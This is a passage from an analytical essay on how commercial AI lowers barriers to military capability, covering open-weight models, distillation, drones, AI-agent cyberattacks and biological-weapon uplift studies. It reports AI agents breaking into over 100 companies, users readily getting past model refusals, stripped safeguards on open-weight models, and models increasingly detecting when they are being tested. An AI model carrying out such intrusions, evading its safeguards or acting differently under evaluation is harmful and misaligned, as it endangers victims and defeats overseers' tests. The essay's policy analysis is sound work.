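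The two proposals overlap. Katzke and Futerman expect the fear of war to help enforce an agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues want threats of sabotage to lead to inspections. Both need rivals to be able to detect a large project. Sabotage can start without a treaty, but restraint by agreement does not require anyone to attack a nuclear-armed state on uncertain evidence.

### Where AI might ease the dilemma

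Better software security is the clearest case in which AI could make one state safer without threatening another. A government that uses AI to fix security flaws in its power grid's software is much like Jervis's householder who puts bars on the windows. Its rival can no longer shut down the grid but is no easier to attack than before, so both states are safer if both do this.

The same work could reveal something about a state's aims. A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can keep it as a weapon or report it. Reporting it protects everyone, including the rival, and gives up a possible means of attack. A state that was planning to attack would be reluctant to do this often, so frequent reporting could serve as a costly signal of the kind Fearon described. The signal would be imperfect because outsiders could count the flaws a government reported but not those it kept.

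The design of some military systems could make their purpose clear. Drones that can fly only a few kilometres from a fixed base are useful for protecting a harbour and nearly useless for attacking a distant one. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right in their more hopeful guess that a swarm of enough defending drones can fill the air around a target, a state might gain security without alarming its neighbours. The neighbours would be reassured only as long as the drones' range was hard to extend. AI analysis could also help outsiders distinguish between civilian and military activity. Hickey thinks the result will depend on whether this benefit outweighs the false information that AI makes easy to produce.

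Kreps suggests that a faster race might be safer. She sees the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. Rapid progress that rivals could observe would shorten that period. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals with roughly the same forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. She expects them to share ways of testing and reporting results, but not the systems themselves.

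Brundage draws the opposite conclusion about speed, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. In 2025 Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would outperform people at almost every valuable task done on a computer. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If Kreps is right about uncertainty, this speed should have helped, but her argument also requires that rivals can follow each other's progress. She admits that openness can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its work loses ground to one that conceals it. A government that believes it is in a close race has more reason than usual to keep its progress secret.

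## How civilian progress lowers the barriers to military capability

A state that trails in AI can still gain from the competition among the leaders, because companies sell most of what they build and give some of it away. The third claim about AI and security is therefore that if civilian companies make a militarily useful technology cheap, more states and armed groups may acquire capabilities that only a few great powers used to have.

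A barrier to entry is any requirement for money, knowledge, materials, equipment or organisation that an actor must meet to gain a military capability. Commercial AI greatly lowers some of these barriers, hardly affects others and raises a few, so how much it helps a newcomer depends on which barriers that newcomer faces.

### Inventing, copying and using a capability

Inventing a weapon, copying it later and using it well in war are different achievements, as the history of the tank shows. Britain invented the tank and first used it in battle in 1916. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from having tanks, built its armoured force in the 1930s around a weapon others had already proved. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many of them had thicker armour and better guns. But the German army used its tanks better because it had learned to combine them with radios,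 aircraft and motorised infantry.

The same distinction applies to AI. Developing the best models is becoming more expensive, while matching last year's models is becoming much cheaper. Neither trend is much evidence of how hard it is for an army to use these models to fight better.

### How civilian progress spreads

Customers and investors, not defence ministries, pay for most AI research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. An army that buys access to the resulting models pays a tiny part of that cost.

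Competition also pushes prices down. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls by about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score, and by 32% a quarter two years later, so a buyer who can wait a year gets most of the saving.

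How fast the price falls depends on the test. Roodman and Bye found a 7- to 10-fold annual fall for game puzzles and a 16- to 19-fold fall for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found a very fast decline, and cites an earlier study that put it at about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3-fold on another. These figures all cover answering test questions. An army that uses a model for real work also pays for failed attempts, people to check the output and equipment to act on it, and these costs may fall much more slowly.

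Low prices don't help buyers whom a company refuses to serve, but those buyers can still use open-weight models. Once developers release these models, they cannot recall them or monitor their use. Chinese companies in particular have used open release to win customers. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Technically's *What's going on with open weight models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by March. Few of the companies involved are thinking about weapons. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), small and medium-sized firms said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority.

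Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

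Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for general ability and hacking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the UK AI Security Institute's view. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests, some with published questions and some with private ones.

| What the estimate covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
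|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, first months of 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Leading Chinese models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Tests with published questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

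The difference between the last two rows suggests that published tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers train with those tests in mind. Three months therefore probably understates the lag for many practical skills. But even ten months is short by military standards. Construction of the US Navy's new missile submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031.

Many people who download the largest models cannot run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips. On the index it uses, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A government can afford the larger set-up, but a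 small armed group would have to rent computing power or use a less capable model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that models that run on a home graphics card lag by a year or less.

Skilled people also carry knowledge between companies, and rivals work out one another's methods from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI showed with its o1 model that training a model to reason at length worked, and several competitors followed within months. But the richest companies also read the published research of poorer ones and can outbid them for staff, so the spread of knowledge doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them.

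### Distillation

Distillation is a more direct way to copy a model. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission. According to the three US security agencies, the companies had sent millions of requests since late 2024, using resellers and shared accounts to hide where the requests came from, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies concluded that this had made development much faster and cheaper. They also disputed the $5.6 million training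 cost that DeepSeek had reported because, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains, it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The six companies did not immediately respond, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). Several leading Chinese developers have denied that distillation explains their progress. Some Americans who favour open models defend the technique as legitimate, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

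Distillation, which uses one AI model to train a smaller one, works better for narrow skills than for broad ability. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1 model scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and 72% on a PhD-level science test. A model about a fifth of its size, which DeepSeek trained using R1, scored 93% in mathematics but only 49% in science. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for a buyer that wants only one skill, as armies often do.

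The coming year should show how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defences against it, and American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen to nine months as a result. If it does, distillation probably mattered a good deal, but Chinese companies are also losing access to rented chips, and the two causes will be hard to separate.

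### The rising cost of the frontier

Meanwhile, the cost of inventing is rising. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the recent progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to run.

This doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall in price, which is for using a model at a level of ability that some company has already paid to reach. A government that is content with that level benefits from the lower price, but one that wants to be the first to reach the next level has to pay for the research, failed experiments and data centres itself, or persuade a company to do so.

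Chips further limit who can build frontier AI. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China finds it this hard to match the leader in hardware, most other countries have little chance. They can become capable users of AI, but they will depend on models that others choose to sell or release.

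### Which barriers fall

| Barrier | Main effect of commercial AI |
|---|---|
| **Money** | Makes software and analysis cheaper, but leadership in AI more expensive |
| **Knowledge** | Makes written expertise easier to use and some research much cheaper |
| **Materials** | Changes little, apart from suggesting substitutes |
| **Equipment** | Lets cheap commercial parts do more, but creates a need for chips |
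| **Organisation** | Helps with routine staff work, but adds new tasks such as testing and retraining |

AI saves an actor more money when software and analysis make up a larger share of a capability's cost. Suppose a capability costs 100, and software and analysis account for 20. If AI divides their cost by 13, the total falls to 80 + 20/13, or about 82. If they account for 80 instead, the total falls to 20 + 80/13, or about 26. A warship is close to the first case, and a hacking tool is close to the second. However cheap AI makes software and analysis, the total cannot fall below the cost of everything else.

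Even where a suitable model already exists, an army has to connect it to its own equipment and test it there. Hickey also counts the cost of research for the particular military purpose. A general-purpose model reduces that cost, but connecting and testing the model still takes engineers, firing ranges and time.

The largest change may be a fall in the cost of knowledge. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives an example from code-breaking. Six mathematicians who each cost $20,000 a month might produce one promising new method a year, at a cost of more than $1 million. The paper estimates that AI agents can generate and test a thousand methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each method costs 30 cents and would be worth trying even if it were four million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' method.

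The example works because a computer can quickly check whether a code-breaking method succeeds. By contrast, engineers have to build a new jet engine and run it for many hours before they know whether the blades will last. AI can help them produce many more designs, but that doesn't make each engine cheaper to build and test. Generous and colleagues, who work at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, expect AI to reduce the talent, material and time that dangerous technologies require. But they wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival.

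Materials are the barrier that AI affects least. An AI system has predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, more than a century's worth at the earlier rate of discovery, but people still have to make a compound and test whether it is useful. Similarly, someone who learns from a model how a reactor works still has to obtain the uranium. AI's effect on equipment is more mixed. Software can compensate for a cheap camera or a weak radio signal, which is partly why small drones have become so effective, but it cannot replace a shipyard.

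### The objection from complexity and organisation

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make the strongest argument that military technology is hard to imitate. They argue that weapons have become vastly more complex since the late nineteenth century, and that this outweighs everything that now helps knowledge to spread. Scholars had often assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can learn from the leader's research without paying for it, and that globalisation and computer espionage make this easier.

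Complexity makes copying harder because the parts of a modern weapon affect one another. A small change to the shape of a stealth aircraft can alter how it appears on radar, how air reaches the engine and how the flight software must respond. Engineers learn to handle such problems by making mistakes over many years. Much of what they learn exists only in the habits of design teams and suppliers, so a spy who steals the blueprints doesn't get it.

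When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made older battleships obsolete, but Germany launched a comparable ship only two years later. German steelmakers and shipyards already had most of the skills they needed. China had far more foreign information to draw on than Germany did when it set out to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, yet its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and Chinese companies struggled for years to build a good enough engine for it. China has since built hundreds of J-20s and flown prototypes of newer designs. Imitating the F-22 was evidently slow but possible, and it took one of the largest industrial economies in the world to do it.

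Michael Horowitz adds a second obstacle in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that whether an actor adopts a military innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organisation has to change. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but armed forces could add them without reorganising completely. Aircraft carriers required both money and a new way of running a navy, so very few countries have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet some long-established armed groups never took it up because it did not fit the way they recruited, trained and fought. In his account, organisations adapt more easily if they experiment a lot, define their purpose broadly and are too young to have settled habits.

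Horowitz also expected innovations to spread faster if their technology has civilian uses, because armed forces don't have to bear the whole cost. His theory therefore implies that commercial AI will reach many armed forces but that far fewer will change enough to benefit from it. Civilian use is already uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Even where civilian use is widespread, an army that wants AI to help choose targets has to collect and label its own data, test the system, retrain officers and decide who may overrule it.

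### Whether AI supplies the missing expertise

Gilli and Gilli wrote before AI models could do much engineering. The barrier they describe is largely a lack of expertise, and companies now sell that expertise by subscription. A ministry that could never have hired enough specialists can use a good model to explain a field to newcomers, find a mistake in a design and write control software. AI can also reduce the need for physical tests. Generous and colleagues report that one AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, and they regard weather simulation as a fair stand-in for the complex simulations behind modern weapons.

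AI models are a partial exception to the claim that complex technology is hard to copy, since competitors match them within months. Rivals can train a copy on a model's answers to millions of queries, download similar models and test the result immediately, but they can't copy a jet engine this way. Advanced chipmaking is the part of the AI industry that most resembles weapons manufacturing, and China remains far behind in it despite enormous effort. On this evidence, Gilli and Gilli are right about complex hardware, but their argument does not extend to software.

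It is less clear whether AI can supply knowledge that is secret or was never written down. A model cannot have learned from secret test reports missing from its training data, but it might work out the same lessons from physics or help a team learn faster from its own failures. Test scores are a poor guide to whether it can. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The evidence on biological weapons is also inconclusive. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices, but that does not show that they would.

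A better test would have teams of engineers who have never worked on jet engines build a small, harmless one. Researchers could give half the teams an AI model and record how long each team took, what it spent and how many of its prototypes failed. If AI supplied only textbook knowledge, the assisted teams would finish their designs sooner but have just as many failures. Fewer failures would suggest that it supplied something closer to experience.

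If AI is weakening the objection, the historical record should show a shrinking delay between a complex weapon's first appearance and the first good copy, most of all in countries that have money but few experienced engineers. If a country with no aerospace industry built a modern fighter engine in five years, that would be very hard to reconcile with Gilli and Gilli's argument. Evidence about organisation would have to come from exercises and wars, because two armies can buy the same software and not use it equally well.

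Leading states will also use AI to improve their weapons, so newcomers may learn to build older fighter aircraft without getting any closer to building the next generation. This would do little to change the balance of power between the strongest states, but it would matter to the newcomers' weaker neighbours and to anyone trying to limit how many countries have the older weapons.

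## What drones, cyberattacks and biological weapons show about entry

Drones, cyberattacks and biological weapons show more than fighter aircraft do about how easily newcomers can acquire weapons built from products already on sale, because a fighter engine is among the hardest things in warfare to copy. All three draw on civilian technology, but a small drone is mostly cheap hardware, a cyberattack is mostly software, and a biological weapon requires skilled laboratory work.

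### Drones

An army used to need a guided missile, an aircraft or a lot of artillery shells to hit one vehicle a few kilometres away. An American Javelin anti-tank missile costs around $200,000. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukrainian soldiers increasingly used first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives and send live video to the pilot's goggles. Hobbyists developed the design for racing. The frames, motors, cameras and chips are commercial parts, most of them Chinese.

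Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. In March 2025 it planned to buy 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year for about $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 each. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones never reached their targets. Including the failures, each drone that reaches its target costs about $1,500 to $3,000, and destroying a tank may take several. That is still cheap compared with a missile, and Watling and Reynolds credited small drones with 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

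AI had little to do with this at first. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) describes Ukrainian forces using it to search drone footage for Russian troops, but people flew the drones. Jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, is one of the main reasons drones miss. Newer guidance software locks on to a target and flies the last stretch without the pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reports that this raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come largely from people who build or use the systems, so they may be too high.

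If they are right and guidance adds $1,500 to a $600 drone, a hit takes about 1.3 drones instead of 6.7 and costs $2,800 instead of $4,000. The $1,500 is roughly the price per kit in a contract for 33,000 kits that Auterion announced in July 2025. The saving in money is modest unless the kits get much cheaper. The saving in pilots' time is larger, and pilots take weeks or months to train. Only about 10,000 of the drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance, so it was mainly commercial hardware that lowered this barrier.

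Armed groups that could not have afforded an air force have benefited too. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and an American general later recalled a day when some 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Hamas used commercial drones against Israeli observation posts at the start of its attack in October 2023. Around the same time, resistance groups in Myanmar overran army bases with the help of many small drones.

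But governments caught up. Iraqi forces retook Mosul with American help, and Myanmar's army bought thousands of drones from China and was recapturing towns by 2025. Both cases fit the findings of earlier wars. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara and colleagues, 2022) argues from the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh that air defences and jamming make drones vulnerable, and that drones work well only with support from other forces. An army that is good at finding the enemy and staying hidden therefore keeps its advantage.

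Evidence from Ukraine in 2025 supports much of this. Russia gathered skilled pilots and engineers in a unit called Rubikon, which hunted Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles and narrowed Ukraine's early lead. States also have an advantage in numbers. In one night that September, Russia launched about 800 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine, and no armed group could build or buy that many. Even Ukraine's industry depends on Chinese parts whose export Beijing can restrict.

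Calcara and colleagues also predicted that drones would do little to narrow the gap between strong and weak states, but this prediction looks less accurate. Ukraine had hardly any navy left in 2022, yet it used sea drones and missiles to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol. In June 2025 its security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at their bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought the number was about 20, half of them beyond repair. Even the lower figure is a lot of damage for cheap quadcopters, although a professional intelligence service spent 18 months preparing the operation.

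Drones were as vulnerable as Calcara and colleagues expected, but a force that pays $600 for each one can afford to lose most of them. Almost any state and many armed groups can now carry out precise short-range attacks, which used to require a well-equipped army. Sustaining these attacks against an enemy who adapts still requires factories, trained crews and an organisation that changes its methods quickly.

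### Cyberattacks

The main barrier to entry in cyberattacks was skill. Lohn notes that states have large teams and some of the most advanced tools, and that criminal groups can also be skilled, sometimes because government hackers moonlight for them. Terrorists and political activists have generally had much less technical ability, and many thrill seekers rely on tools published by others. AI lowers the barrier if it lets these weaker attackers do what only states and the best criminals could do before.

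Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at levels from technically minded beginner to expert with more than ten years' experience. It also puts them into simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. No defenders watch these networks, and setting off alarms doesn't count against a model, so a well-defended company should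 be harder to attack.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Lyptus Research, a safety firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, ten professional testers and a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that spending more increased what a model could do. GPT-5.3 Codex handled tasks of about 3 hours on one budget and 10.5 hours on a budget five times as large.

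Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected users, so a newcomer was more likely to get an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and finished level with a model nearly seven months older. A full run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for either of the two Claude models compared. DeepSeek's V4-Pro got less far but cost only $1.19 per run, so an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude.

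Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026), written for Epoch AI in October, estimated the lag using Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, an open model that is six and a half months behind can complete tasks a little over a third as long as the best closed model can. The gap may be much smaller on particular skills. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and it scored 84.5% on one test of this, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of those models did better than GLM-5.3 at turning flaws into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

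GLM-5.3 can still do a good deal of damage. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes shortly before users receive them. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding and fixing the flaw quickly would not have protected users until they received the update.

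Attackers are already using AI agents in this way. Starting in late September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, most of them online shops, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents broke into more than 100 companies and typically took about 23 hours for each. Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher who watched them work, estimated the total cost at about $5,000, or $50 per break-in, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. Fagerland thought some of the techniques were well beyond an amateur's ability. The harm was apparently limited. Deere, the tractor maker, found no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support pages.

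October brought so many incidents that security specialists began to call it "Black October". *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, in The Business Times, describes a Reuters survey of 16 firms that respond to, insure against or otherwise deal with hacks. Most saw a sharp rise in break-ins, often of 30 to 100%. However, Sophos and Huntress counted no more incidents than a year earlier, and Rapid7's total rose by 41% while its number of severe cases stayed level.

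These counts don't show how many attackers were new. A gang that used to attack ten companies a month and now attacks thirty adds as much to the total as two new gangs attacking ten each. Fagerland's observations are better evidence of entry, because he could see how little the hacker contributed. He found about two dozen cases of people using the same software maliciously, but their skills and backgrounds are mostly unknown.

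Shortly before the surge in reported hacks, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this at the end of October, though he admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that a flaw in Firefox is only one part of an attack, since the attacker also has to get people to visit a malicious website. The number of severe cases Rapid7 recorded stayed level, which fits his view that AI has so far increased the volume of attacks more than their severity.

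The most serious operations also still seem to come from experienced attackers. Wilson's *What happened in Black October?* reports that many people blamed a North Korean group for stealing $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, by far the largest theft of its kind. States are using AI agents as well. In late 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in another Asian country in August.

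A single person with a few thousand dollars can now break into many poorly defended organisations, which previously took a skilled team or a lot of time. To cause lasting damage to a state, attackers still need more than access, including knowledge of the particular systems they want to disrupt and a way past the people watching for them. Some of that knowledge is becoming easier to acquire. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* reports that researchers at the security firm Claroty, working with AI, developed working attacks on a type of supermarket refrigeration system in 28 minutes for about $6. Somebody had attacked the same type of system in French supermarkets that month, though nobody has confirmed that they used AI.

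### Chemical and biological weapons

Hardly anyone outside governments has made biological weapons work. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its secret programme. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with several trained scientists, killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent, but its attempts to use biological weapons caused no known casualties.

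In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) showed how easily software can propose poisonous molecules. Their program suggests possible drugs and normally marks down molecules likely to be toxic. For a conference on the security implications of new science, they made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as dangerous enough to meet their threshold. Some were known nerve agents, and many were new.

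Urbina and colleagues made none of these 40,000 substances, which The Ploughshares Monitor called "new possible biochemical weapons". Each was a prediction that could have been wrong. Even if it was right, someone who wanted a weapon would still have to find a way to make the substance, obtain ingredients that governments control, produce enough of it without poisoning themselves, keep it from breaking down and deliver it. Aum Shinrikyo already knew of several deadly chemicals, and its difficulties came at these later stages. The experiment shows that AI has removed the barrier of identifying deadly chemicals, which had not been stopping anyone. A program that could reliably plan the later stages would be much more worrying.

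Language models may help with those stages, because they can explain a procedure and suggest why it went wrong. Researchers have tested this mainly in biology, where the models do very well on written tests. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.

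Language models can also give beginners some of that ability. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The researchers had results from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with language models did better than the experts on three of them.

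The best test of laboratory work so far had a very different result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in the summer of 2025 that gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet and the best AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

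The difference of one person is not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the results are also consistent with AI nearly doubling a novice's chances. Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI did better on 16 of 17 measures, and a statistical model gave a probability of between 81 and 96% that AI helped people get further through the individual tasks. Still, the great majority of both groups failed. Carrying out a correct written instruction by hand is evidently much harder than understanding it, and even a participant who completed the tasks would have been far from having a weapon.

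The trial has two important limits. It tested models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, can follow a project for much longer and may be better at guiding a beginner. It also recruited only novices. Trained biologists, and governments that employ many of them, already have the practical skill that the participants lacked, so better advice might help them more than it helps novices, or they might hardly need it. For states, knowing how to run a biological weapons programme was seldom the main obstacle. The Biological Weapons Convention bans these programmes but has no verification system.

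AI has therefore made expert knowledge of chemistry and biology much easier to obtain, but nobody has shown that it has given any new group the ability to make a chemical or biological weapon. The evidence that it could not do so is weaker than it was a year ago, because the models have improved since the trial.

### The safeguards that developers apply

Companies cannot rely on a shortage of practical skill to keep novices from making biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous content and block it. That year, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the most serious risks.

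A company that runs a model on its own computers can also train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, ban those who misuse it, and reserve the riskiest abilities for customers it has vetted. None of these measures is reliable alone. About 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information out of the models. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies appeared to use Claude Code, a closed product, alongside DeepSeek. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Boulanin and colleagues found that the major companies' efforts are inconsistent and that some explain their methods more openly than others.

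Open-weight models are harder to protect, since the developer cannot monitor or recall them. AISI explains that anyone with the trained parameters can often undo a model's training to refuse. In its tests, the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro presented little obstacle. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation.

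Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. It postponed the public release by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access to look for flaws. Two weeks is very little time for the many organisations that take months to install a fix. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders a longer head start if they have access to the better models and use it. Defenders have no comparable head start in biology, because a vaccine or a stock of protective equipment takes much longer to prepare than a software update.

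### Where entry has widened most

| | Who could do it before | Who can do it now | What became cheaper | What still limits newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precise attack with small drones** | Armies with guided missiles or aircraft | Most states and many armed groups | Airframes, cameras, chips and, more recently, guidance | Mass production, trained crews and constant adaptation |
| **Breaking into many organisations** | States and skilled criminals | Individuals with a few thousand dollars | Skill and working time | Well-defended targets, and turning access into lasting damage |
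| **Chemical and biological weapons** | States and, once, a rich cult | No new group that anyone has identified | Written expertise | Practical skill, materials, testing and delivery |

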